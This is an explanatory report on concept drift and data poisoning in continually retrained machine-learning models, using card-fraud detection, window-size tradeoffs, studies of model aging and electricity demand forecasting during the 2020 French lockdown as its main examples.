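# Concept drift and data poisoning in machine-learning models that keep learning

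## What adaptive models, drift and poisoning are

A machine-learning model derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. The rule works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones, but in most practical uses they become less alike over time, as customers change their habits, prices move and thieves find new methods. Many operators therefore let a model continue learning from the data that arrive while it is in use. This keeps the model current, but it also gives anyone who can contribute data some influence over it. Such a model can go wrong because the world has changed, which researchers call concept drift, or because somebody has fed it misleading data, which they call poisoning.

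Payment fraud is a good example of both. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system based on the one their industrial partner runs. Fixed rules first refuse plainly fraudulent requests. For each remaining purchase, a model computes a probability of fraud from the amount, the time, the merchant and the cardholder's recent habits, such as average spending. Investigators have time to check only a few purchases a day, so they call the cardholders about the highest-scoring ones and record each as genuine or fraudulent. Answers about the rest come later, as some cardholders dispute charges and the card company counts every purchase still undisputed after a set period (a month, say) as genuine. At the end of each day, the company retrains the model on the purchases that now have an answer and uses the new version to score the next day's purchases.

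### Label delay

A record's label is the answer attached to it, here "fraudulent" or "genuine", and the label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured part of this delay in a working system. Investigators blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Some cardholders reported frauds weeks after they happened.

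*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives longer delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender has to wait for the loan to run its course. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more before they judge how well a fraud model did. These figures probably conflict less with the week to ten days than they seem to, because one confirmed fraud is enough to block a card, whereas a reasonably complete set of labels isn't available until the slowest complaints arrive.

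A newly trained model can therefore already be out of date. If full labels take a month to arrive, the version the company trains tonight learns mostly from purchases at least a month old, plus the few recent ones that investigators checked. Those few are unrepresentative, because the model picked them out as suspicious. The default label also adds errors, since a fraud that neither the investigators nor the cardholder noticed goes into the training data as a genuine purchase. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out that many studies assume true labels are available immediately after the prediction.

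### Frozen and adaptive models

The fraud model is an adaptive model, which means that its operator or an automatic routine updates its parameters (the numbers that define its rule) using data that arrive after it goes into use. A frozen model keeps the same parameters until someone replaces it. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) calls a fraud model with no provision for drift "static", which means nearly the same as "frozen".

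*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes adaptive learning as a loop. The model predicts the label of a new case. When the true label arrives later, the system measures the error and may use the labelled case to update the model. Some systems update after each record, while others, like the card company's, retrain on a batch of records.

The distinction between adaptive and frozen models is not completely sharp. An adaptive model is in effect frozen between retrainings, and *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of retraining policies, adds that the old version keeps making predictions on changed data until the new one is running. A frozen model may also respond to recent events through its inputs. If one input is the cardholder's average spending over the past month, that figure changes with the cardholder's habits, but the rule that turns it into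 a fraud score does not change.

### What counts as drift

Write *x* for what the model has to go on, the details of a purchase, and *y* for the outcome, fraudulent or genuine. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of every combination of the two, for instance of a large online purchase at night that is also a fraud. Gama and colleagues say that concept drift has occurred between two times when the joint distribution at the first differs from that at the second:

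P₀(*x*, *y*) ≠ P₁(*x*, *y*)

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give an equivalent definition in which a stream is free of drift exactly when the data are statistically independent of time. In a drift-free stream of purchase records, for example, a record with its date removed would not help anyone guess when the purchase took place.

The joint distribution is a product of two parts, P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*). The first part, P(*x*), describes which purchases people make. The second, P(*y*|*x*), is the probability of fraud given the details of the purchase, which the fraud model estimates. Real drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), whether or not P(*x*) also changes. Virtual drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(*x*) only.

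Suppose, with invented figures, that the only detail the model has is whether a purchase took place in a shop or online.

| | Online share of purchases | Fraud rate in shops | Fraud rate online | Overall fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28% |
| After virtual drift | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| After real drift | 20% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.68% |

In the second row, customers have moved online. The overall fraud rate almost doubles, but a model that had correctly learned the two separate rates is still accurate. In the third row, customers shop as before, but thieves have become better at online fraud, and the model now understates the online risk by a factor of three. Someone watching only the overall rate would have trouble telling these situations apart.

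Virtual drift can make a model less accurate. A model that met few online purchases in training may have learned their fraud rate badly, and this hurts its accuracy much more once half of all purchases are online. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) cite a similar argument that accuracy on a type of case matters more when that type becomes more frequent. They also note that real drift may affect only part of the data. For example, a new type of fraud changes the probabilities for the purchases it involves, while older types continue unchanged.

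Researchers define "concept drift" differently. Webb and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution, as do Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Learning under Concept Drift*. Others use it only for changes in P(*y*|*x*). *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, does this and calls a change in P(*x*) "data drift". Gama and colleagues use both senses. In their abstract, the term refers primarily to a changing relation between inputs and outcome, but their formal definition covers the whole joint distribution. From here on, this report uses "concept drift", or simply "drift", in the wider sense. "Distribution shift" is broader still and covers any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, whether or not that difference arises over time. For example, a fraud model trained in one country and used in another faces distribution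 shift from its first day.

### How drift unfolds

Researchers usually distinguish four patterns of drift. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another more or less at once, as when a factory swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate, with the new one appearing more and more often. Gama and colleagues give the example of a reader whose interest moves from articles about houses to articles about holiday homes, but who returns to the old topic for a while. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. Webb and colleagues mention a phone app that its owner uses one way at home and another at work.

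Gradual and incremental drift are hard to tell apart. Under gradual drift, each record belongs to either the old situation or the new one and only the proportions change, whereas incremental drift produces records that fit neither. Webb and colleagues give the arrival of chip cards as an example of incremental drift, because new kinds of fraud spread as more customers receive the cards. But each customer has either an old card or a new one, so the example could also count as gradual drift under Gama and colleagues' wording. Some authors do not distinguish the two. Webb and colleagues do, but their formal definitions allow a change to be both.

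Sources also disagree about whether recurring changes count as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as an unforeseeable change, so it treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept, not as drift. Webb and colleagues treat the seasons as a standard case of cyclical drift. The answer depends largely on the model's inputs. If the fraud model has the month as an input, it can learn that large purchases of toys are normal in December, and a December like the last one does not change P(*y*|*x*). Without the month, the same purchases look like a new pattern every year.

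### Noise, outliers and blips

A surprising record may be noise or an outlier rather than a sign of drift. Noise is random error that is always present to some degree, such as when a cardholder forgets a purchase and disputes it or a clerk enters the wrong amount. As long as these errors occur at a steady rate, the distribution of the recorded data stays the same. An outlier is a one-off event, such as a customer buying a piano. Gama and colleagues hold that a model should not adapt to outliers, and that a good adaptive system should respond to drift while staying robust to noise.

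The two demands conflict. A single odd purchase may be an outlier or the first instance of a new habit. Only later purchases can show which it is, and the label delay adds to the wait. Lu and colleagues trace the idea of concept drift back to early work that aimed to show that noise at one time may be information at another.

Webb and colleagues call a brief run of records from a different distribution a blip. Their example is Cyber Monday, the American day of online sales after Thanksgiving. Researchers disagree on whether a blip counts as drift and whether a model should adjust to it. A model that adjusts to Cyber Monday may perform worse on Tuesday, unless the system detects that the blip is over and restores the old version.

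### Poisoning and evasion

Everything described so far happens without anyone trying to mislead the model. Poisoning means supplying data intended to corrupt what a model learns. For example, someone might get misleading records into the training data so that the next version of the model treats a whole class of frauds as ordinary shopping. Evasion means shaping an input so that the model misjudges it, without changing the model. A thief who keeps purchases close to the cardholder's usual spending so that the score stays low is practising evasion. Each evasion attempt affects only the input the attacker shaped, whereas a successfully poisoned model also makes the mistake on purchases the attacker had nothing to do with.

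*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two ways poisoning can harm models that learn from a stream. False data can imitate drift, so that the model adapts to a change that never happened, or slow the model's adaptation to a real change. Adversarial drift is a change that someone deliberately produces in the stream to mislead a model or its drift detector. It differs from noise because an attacker can choose errors that all push the model in the same direction, whereas random labelling errors fall on all sorts of purchases and partly cancel out.

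When thieves adopt a new method, P(*y*|*x*) changes. Correctly labelled records of their thefts show what fraud now looks like, so the model should learn from them. Criminal intent alone does not make these records poison. Fraud that nobody notices is harder to classify. The thief wanted only to get past the model, but after a month the purchase counts as genuine and enters the training data with the wrong label. This does some of the damage of poisoning, although nobody set out to corrupt the training data.

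### Four combinations

A frozen model goes out of date when the world it models changes. If thieves move to a new method, the card company's scores are wrong from that day and stay wrong until someone notices and replaces the model. Under purely virtual drift, the scores may stay accurate if the model had already learned the newly common purchases well enough.

An adaptive model recovers from the same change, but only after a delay, because the new frauds have to be labeled and the company has to retrain the model. Until then, the old version keeps scoring purchases. The model can also adapt when it should not. For example, it can train on a run of noise or a sale day and lose some of what it learned from ordinary weeks.

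Attackers target a frozen model in use mainly through evasion. Because the model does not change, a trick that works today will probably keep working for as long as the company uses that version. Poisoned records cannot change the model during use, but they may have been in its original training data and may be accumulating in the data for its replacement.

An attacker can both evade an adaptive model and poison it. Retraining can stop a method of evasion once enough of the frauds are correctly labelled, but it also lets in poisoned records, which continue to affect the model after the attack ends, until it discards them or gives them less weight. A model that forgets old data quickly recovers sooner from poisoning and adapts sooner to genuine changes, but each new record also has more influence on it. Ten thousand false purchases make up 1% of the data for a model that learns from the last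 million records, and 10% for one that learns from the last hundred thousand.

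## How models update on new data, and how much past data they should keep

An operator who updates a model must decide how long old records should influence it. Each update method has a setting that controls this, and the best setting depends on how noisy the records are and how fast the world changes.

### Ways of updating

The card company retrains its model each night on a sliding window of records, such as those from the last 90 days. Every record in the window gets full weight, and older records get none.

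Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of old records gradually. At time *t*, a record from time *s* has the weight e^(−μ(*t*−*s*)), where μ is the forgetting factor. If μ is 0.01, a record that is 100 steps old counts 37% as much as a new one, and a record that is 300 steps old counts 5% as much. The weighted average age of the data is about 1/μ steps, here 100, so 1/μ is a rough measure of the model's memory. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, fit a forecasting model in this way by minimising the weighted sum of its past squared errors:

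Σ e^(−μ(*t*−*s*)) × (actual value at *s* − predicted value at *s*)²

They chose the value of μ that gave the smallest error over the last year of their training data, which ended in August 2019, before the pandemic. That makes it a good choice for similar years.

In a Kalman filter, the size of each correction depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. Suppose a filter tracks how much a customer typically spends per purchase, and the current estimate is $50. The filter predicts $50 for the next purchase. The customer spends $100, so the error is $50. The filter multiplies this error by a fraction called the gain and adds the result to its estimate. The gain is

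*K* = *P* / (*P* + σ²)

where *P* is the variance of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, and σ² is the variance of single purchases around the typical amount. If σ² is 100 and *P* is 1, the gain is about 0.01 and the new estimate is $50.50. If *P* is 100, the gain is 0.5 and the new estimate is $75.

Each correction lowers *P*, because the record has added information. The filter then adds an allowance, *Q*, for drift that may happen before the next record. If *Q* is zero, the gain keeps shrinking and the filter ends up averaging all the records so far. If *Q* is positive, the gain settles above zero and old records keep losing weight. Obst and colleagues also tried raising *Q* sharply for a single step at the start of the French lockdown, so that the model would relearn quickly. Such an increase also gives extra weight to any false records that arrive just afterwards.

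An operator can update only part of a model. The electricity model adds up separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other factors. For the two methods just described, Obst and colleagues kept the shapes of the curves and updated only a multiplier for each, because a model with few numbers to re-estimate can react to a break after few records.

An online gradient step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error on the newest record. For a plain average, the step moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value, which is the same as exponential forgetting. In a neural network, the influence of old records fades less predictably. Training on new material can quickly erase an old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another option is to start from the old parameters and take a limited number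 of gradient steps on a batch of new data, which keeps the model fairly close to the old one. Obst and colleagues used 50 to 100 steps.

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. In one simple design, the operator trains a new model on each month's records and drops the oldest one. With twelve models, a month of poisoned data corrupts only one, but that model stays in the ensemble for a year. Operators can also weight the models by recent accuracy, as Obst and colleagues did with a dozen forecasting models.

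Some operators retrain a model only when a drift detector raises an alarm. This avoids needless retraining, but the model stays out of date if the detector misses a change. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) criticizes the usual alarm rule for ignoring the cost of retraining. The paper's method forecasts how well the current model and its possible replacements will perform, then weighs the cost of errors against the cost of retraining, allowing for uncertainty in those forecasts.

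### The best window for a drifting average

An average of the last *w* records is about the simplest adaptive model, and it is enough to show what choosing a window size involves. The derivation and figures below are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

Suppose each record equals a true level plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the true level rises by Δ at every step. The average then has two sources of error. Noise contributes a variance of σ²/*w*, which shrinks as the window grows. The average also lags behind, because the records in the window are about *w*/2 steps old on average, and the level has risen by about Δ*w*/2 since then. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives the expected squared error:

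squared error ≈ σ²/*w* + Δ²*w*²/4

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero:

−σ²/*w*² + Δ²*w*/2 = 0, so *w* = (2σ²/Δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the best window is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27 records.

Now suppose someone plants three records, each 50 units too high. While all three are in the window, they raise the average by 150/*w*.

| Window | Error from noise | Lag behind the true level | Typical total error without an attack | Shift from three planted records |
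|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.3 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 16.7 |
| 27 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 270 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0.56 |

Lengthening the window from 27 to 270 records cuts the effect of the planted records to a tenth. But the average then constantly lags by 13.5 units, which is more than twice the damage the attack would have done with the shorter window. Lengthening it only to 40 records is a much better tradeoff. This cuts the effect of the planted records by a third and raises the ordinary error by only about 8%, because the error changes slowly near its minimum. An operator who worries about poisoning therefore has some reason to choose a window slightly longer than the one that is best for clean data.

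A longer window protects the average only against a limited number of planted records. If an attacker supplies a steady 10% of all records, each 50 units too high, the average will end up 5 units too high however long the window is, though a longer window delays the full effect.

Exponential forgetting with μ = 2/*w* has about the same noise and lag as a window of *w* records, but an attack's effect starts larger and then fades gradually. With μ = 2/27, the three planted records at first raise the estimate by about 10, because the newest records weigh most. After another 27 steps, the effect has fallen to about 1.3. In the window of 27, the shift stays at 5.6 until the planted records leave and then disappears.

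Changing the window size cannot compensate for labels that arrive late. In the example, if each outcome becomes known 30 steps after the prediction, the true level moves another 3 units in that time, which adds to the lag from averaging.

### Why one fixed window is not enough

A window of 27 is best only for a drift of 0.1 per step. If the level drifts ten times as fast, the best window is about 6, and keeping 27 gives a typical error of 13.6 instead of 5.1. If it drifts a tenth as fast, the best window is about 126, and a window of 27 discards nearly four-fifths of the records worth using.

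A window of past data short enough to follow a fast trend may be too short to include the last winter. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained the same neural network on weather data from the Swiss city of Basel, once on a full year and once on three months. The three-month version, trained on only part of the seasonal cycle, had errors that rose and fell more regularly over the year and reached higher peaks.

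The derivation also assumes steady drift. If the level suddenly jumps by 50 units and stays there, then after ten new records an average over 27 records has moved 18.5 units toward the new level, while an average over 270 has moved 1.9. Each average lies between the old and new levels until its window contains only new records. Once both windows do, the longer one is more accurate because it averages out more noise.

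*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports the same pattern for a neural network that flags unusual records. Its experiment compared training windows of 100 to 2,000 records on a stream containing a drift. The window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the window of 100 but ended up more accurate. A window of 1,000 recovered considerably faster than 2,000 and had the second-best final accuracy, clearly behind 2,000. The final design combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 records, so that some adapt early and others are steadier later.

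After a jump, it is best to discard all earlier data and let the window grow as new records arrive. But this requires knowing that a jump has happened. In the example, a genuine jump of 50 and an attack with records 50 units too high look much the same for the first three records. If the operator discards the old data at that point and the new records are planted, they alone determine the average.

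### Learning without knowing the rate of drift

Theorists have studied the same compromise for models that sort cases into two classes. If a model learns from the last *r* records and the distribution changes by at most Δ per step, its error has a statistical part of order √(ν/*r*) and a drift part of order *r*Δ. Here ν is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. The total error is smallest when *r* is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). This window has the same form as the one for the drifting average, with the model's flexibility in place of the noise. If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. More flexible models need longer windows, which is consistent with re-estimating only a few multipliers in the electricity model.

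Earlier algorithms needed to know a limit on Δ in advance, but this limit is not known in practice. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes this requirement. Its algorithm starts with the newest record and repeatedly tries to double the window, comparing the last *r* records with the last 2*r* each time. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, the algorithm accepts the longer window, which has less noise. Otherwise, it stops and keeps the last *r* records.

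For a two-class model, the comparison works by reversing the labels in the newer half of the data and searching for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on both halves together. If the two halves follow the same pattern, reversing one makes them contradict each other, so any rule gets about half the records wrong. If the pattern has changed, some rule can fit both the older half and the reversed newer half, and its low error indicates drift.

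Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee any fixed window could give, apart from a very small extra term. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. When there is no drift, the window grows to cover most of the data and the error goes to zero as records accumulate. The algorithm also keeps useful records when changes cancel out. In one of their examples, the correct labels in two small regions flip back and forth, so every step brings a change of size Δ but the changes don't accumulate. A method that assumes constant drift of Δ would discard useful records in this case.

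The result is limited in practice because it assumes that the records are independent of each other and because finding the best rule exactly is too slow for many kinds of model. The constants in the proof are also large (one is 21), so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error grows with drift than for estimating its size in a particular application. It also does not protect against poisoning, because planted records count as part of the current distribution. Enough of them among the newest records could make the two halves look different and stop the window from growing, which would give the planted records more weight.

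Later work applies the idea to other problems. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) uses it for the ranges that a model gives around its predictions. If drift per step is at most Δ, the best window is of order Δ^(−2/3), and the paper's algorithm does about as well as that window without knowing Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal's estimate of statistical error was the same for every distribution, easy or hard, which they listed as an open problem. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) instead estimates this error from the data when learning how often each category in a set occurs. For networks that change over time, *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) gives an algorithm whose window shrinks after abrupt or accumulated drift and grows in stable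 periods.

*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) examines when old data stop being useful after a change. It compares a model trained on all data since the start with one that starts from scratch at every change. The first model has a head start from the old data, but if the old data conflict with the new, it learns a compromise that never quite fits the new situation. The second model does badly at first but improves later, and it has the lower average error if the new situation lasts longer than a threshold called the critical task duration. In a test with controlled drift, a model trained on a window of recent data did better than both.

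Lanzillota and colleagues assume that the learner knows when each change happens, which is rarely true of a fraud model. They also limit their conclusion to systems judged by current performance alone. Where old knowledge matters for its own sake, they consider keeping all the data the right standard. Recurring drift is a clear reason to keep at least some old data, since last December's records become useful again this December.

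### How quickly frozen models age

Models often become less accurate when they aren't updated. The best-known measurements of this come from Vela and colleagues, who call the decline "AI aging". In each trial they picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later period. They divided the later squared error by the model's error at the time of training. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and saw degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for about a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors widened.

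*91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, a post by Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, applies this figure to machine-learning models in general, but the sample is too narrow to support that. Of the 32 datasets, 15 are about delays at American airports and 11 are about the prices of individual shares, so most of the results come from two kinds of problem. The paper also doesn't specify how much error had to rise to count as degradation. A model can remain useful even after a large relative rise in error. If it initially explains 90% of the variance in the outcome, it still explains 80% after its squared error doubles, provided the variance hasn't changed.

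Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift cannot fully explain. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, and found that a simple linear model stayed accurate for years on a dataset where a neural network began to fail after one year. The contrast is good evidence that some models are more sensitive to drift than others, but it does not show that a model can age without drift. A frozen model's expected error stays the same as long as the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes does. The datasets they kept could still have had slow changes in the outcome, or changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs.

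A model's error rate does not always rise as its data drifts. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of datasets for testing models on tables of records, includes insurance and housing data on which errors rise over time, but also loan data on which they seem to fall. Its explanation is that drift can make the later cases easier. Even then, a model trained on data from the later period would have done better than the old one. An operator who watches only the error rate would not see this difference.

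Newer studies report very different speeds of decline. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUC of a classifier for questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 suggests that some of the patterns the model relied on had reversed. Retraining every quarter produced clear jumps in accuracy.

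Hospital models can lose accuracy because of a change in record-keeping. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) used published lists of inputs to rebuild two commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over time, the AUC dropped by 0.08 to 0.20 for one model and by 0.02 to 0.05 for the other. A major cause of the larger drop was a switch to a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015. When the researchers retrained the first model without those codes, the drop was 0.15 smaller. These were replicas, so the figures do not measure how the commercial products performed.

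A model that loses accuracy slowly can still be less accurate than one that loses it faster. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of neural network on data up to a cutoff date and tested them on later periods. One task was to tell the sex of American high-school students from yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The best convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns in an image, were about 93% accurate on the period they had trained through and lost almost 14 percentage points on later years. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure lost only 7 points, but it started from about 69%. On average, the networks that declined faster were still far more accurate on future portraits, although their lead disappeared over the longest gaps between training and testing. When sorting scientific papers by subject, most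 models lost only about 3 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the strongest models pick up details specific to their period, such as hairstyles, which later change. They acknowledge that model size may explain part of the difference, since the smallest version of several designs also declined less on the portraits. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports a similar contrast among clinical models. The method with the slowest decline over eight years, 1.77%, also had the poorest worst-case performance. A model trained only on the most recent year lost 11.5% within two years when tested at another hospital system, compared with 2.64% for the paper's proposed method.

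Since operators cannot always retrain a model, researchers have also tried to predict how its parameters will change. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, first showed that a news-summarising model trained only on older articles had 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) than a version updated with more recent data. They then tried averaging past versions of a model and extrapolating the trend in its parameters, on tasks that included news, scientific papers, satellite images and yearbook portraits. None of these methods consistently did better than using the latest version.

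## Demand forecasts and fraud checks in lockdowns and natural disasters

Most of the declines described so far took months or years. In March 2020, lockdowns changed how people worked, shopped and used electricity within a few days, and models that had learned from earlier years began to make large errors. Electricity forecasting provides the best evidence on what reduced these errors. Forecasters find out the true demand soon after each prediction, and many grid operators publish it, so researchers can test different models on the same weeks.

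### The French lockdown

Power companies forecast demand, which they call load, to decide which power stations to run. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, relies chiefly on additive models like the one described earlier. Obst and colleagues at EDF's research division trained such a model on French data from January 2012 to August 2019, with a separate version for each half-hour of the day. Its inputs included the calendar, the temperature, and the load one day and one week earlier.

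Models of this kind usually have an average error of about 1% of the true load. In the first weeks of lockdown the error was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. The researchers compared a frozen model with several adaptive ones over the same period. The table gives each model's average error as a percentage of the true load.

| Method | Sept 2019 to March 15, 2020 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
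|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Frozen model, corrected for its recent errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Kalman filter, no drift allowance | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter, no drift allowance, declared break | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Kalman filter with drift allowance | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with drift allowance, declared break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
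| Fine-tuning on French lockdown data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Adjustment copied from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Adjustment from Italy, then French fine-tuning | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| Weighted combination of twelve forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

When the drift allowance *Q* is zero, the Kalman filter gives a day of lockdown no more weight than any earlier day, so years of ordinary days outweigh a few unusual weeks. In the first month, this filter did hardly better than the frozen model. The researchers reduced the error to 3.66% by using a positive *Q* chosen to suit the training data. That filter still adapted too slowly because the years before 2020 contained nothing like a lockdown.

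The researchers declared a break by raising *Q* sharply for a single day, as described earlier. With a declared break, the two filters had almost the same error, so knowing when the break came mattered much more than having the right forgetting rate beforehand.

The lockdown took legal effect at midday on March 17, but the researchers, with hindsight, counted March 16 as its first day because people had already changed their behaviour. An operator has to choose the date before knowing what happens in the following weeks. Many other changes are harder to recognise than a national lockdown because they are not announced.

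Fine-tuning adjusts all the old parameters on the new data, including the shapes of the curves, which the Kalman filters kept fixed. But in the first month the fine-tuned model did only about as well as the filters with a declared break, and afterwards it did slightly worse.

None of these methods can learn from French lockdown data before such data exist, so the researchers turned to Italy, which had locked down on March 9, a week before France. They fine-tuned an Italian model and measured how its parameters changed. They then scaled the changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model, but did not transfer the time-of-year curve because it differs too much between countries. On March 16 and 17, the adjusted model had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the Kalman filter with drift allowance and a declared break, and 3,005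 for the frozen model.

The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. After mid-April, the copied adjustment made forecast errors almost twice as large as the frozen model's. Fine-tuning on French data corrected this, so Italy's experience was useful mainly as a starting point.

One of the twelve forecasts in the weighted combination treated every day as a Saturday, because the daily pattern of demand in lockdown looked like a Saturday's. On its own, this forecast was poor, with errors of 6.09% in the first month and 8.40% later. But it predicted too little while most of the others predicted too much, and including it cut the combined error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the second period it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

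These figures probably make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because the researchers used measured temperatures, whereas an operator would have had only a weather forecast. Even so, the lowest error in the first month was about twice the normal error. Adaptation brought the forecasts close to their usual accuracy only in the later period, when demand had also become more stable.

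### Why yesterday's load was not enough

The frozen model used the previous day's load as an input, so it received new data every day. It still failed because it had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, and the lockdown disrupted that pattern.

Suppose, with invented figures, that France normally uses 50 gigawatts at some hour on a Sunday and 60 at the same hour on a Monday. A model that used only the previous day's load would learn to multiply Sunday's load by 1.2. In lockdown, Sunday's load is 45 and Monday's is 46, since most offices stay closed. The model's input includes the drop on Sunday, but it still predicts 54 for Monday. It makes the opposite mistake at the end of the week. If the load normally falls from 60 on Friday to 52 on Saturday, the model has learned to predict a fall of 13%. In lockdown, it therefore predicts 40 for Saturday after a Friday load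 of 46, but people use 45.

The fine-tuned parameters fit this explanation. Only those attached to past load changed noticeably. The weight on the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all for Monday, and rose for Saturday. The weight on the load a week earlier also fell, because demand was declining from week to week.

This was real drift in the sense introduced earlier, because the same calendar date, temperature and recent load now led to different demand. Giving the model new input values could not correct its forecasts, because the relationship it had learned between those inputs and demand no longer held.

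### Data on people's movements

Forecasters can also give a model an input that reflects the cause of the change. Offices use less electricity when fewer people travel to work, and phone companies could measure the fall in travel almost immediately. If demand depends on temperature, the calendar and travel in a stable way, a lockdown amounts to real drift for a model without travel data but mostly virtual drift for a model with it. The model still needs examples of days with little travel to learn how they affect demand.

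*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) tested the use of mobility data to forecast electricity demand in 12 regions of the United States and Europe. The data were Apple's counts of requests for directions and Google's measures of visits to places such as shops, stations and workplaces. Nobody forecast these movements, so the model used the current day's figures to predict the next day's demand.

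The researchers trained one neural network on data from 2018 and 2019 and then froze it. They trained a second network of the same design on data from February 15 to April 30, 2020, and a third on the same months with the movement data added. For the last version, they sorted the 12 regions into four groups and shared part of the network within each group, so that each region's forecasts could draw on lockdown data from the others in its group. They tested every version on the first half of May 2020. The table gives the average percentage errors for three regions and the simple average over all 12.

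| Region | Frozen | Retrained | Retrained with movement data | Movement data and shared training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 15.0 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Boston | 6.6 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| France | 22.7 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Average of 12 regions | 11.4 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

Retraining on recent data alone made the forecasts worse in seven of the twelve regions. It discarded two years of data, including every summer and most of every winter, and kept almost eleven weeks during which people's behaviour was changing. The retrained model also fitted those weeks too closely and did much worse in the second week of the test than in the first. Training on a very short window can therefore be as harmful as not retraining at all, even when behaviour really has changed.

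The comparison probably overstates how much movement data would help a good forecaster. Chen and colleagues intended their frozen network to represent the models that operators use. But its error for France was 22.7%, about seven times that of EDF's frozen model over a longer period that includes the same weeks. Differences in the weather data are unlikely to explain so large a gap. EDF's adaptive models had errors below 2% without movement data, though they had the advantage of measured temperatures.

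Operators' own forecasts got worse in some places. Chen and colleagues compared published forecasts for randomly chosen days in April 2019 and April 2020. In California, the average overestimate grew from 1.28% to 5.39%, even though staff had been adjusting the forecasts by hand for weeks. In Germany, the error shrank, from an underestimate of 3.51% to an overestimate of 2.49%.

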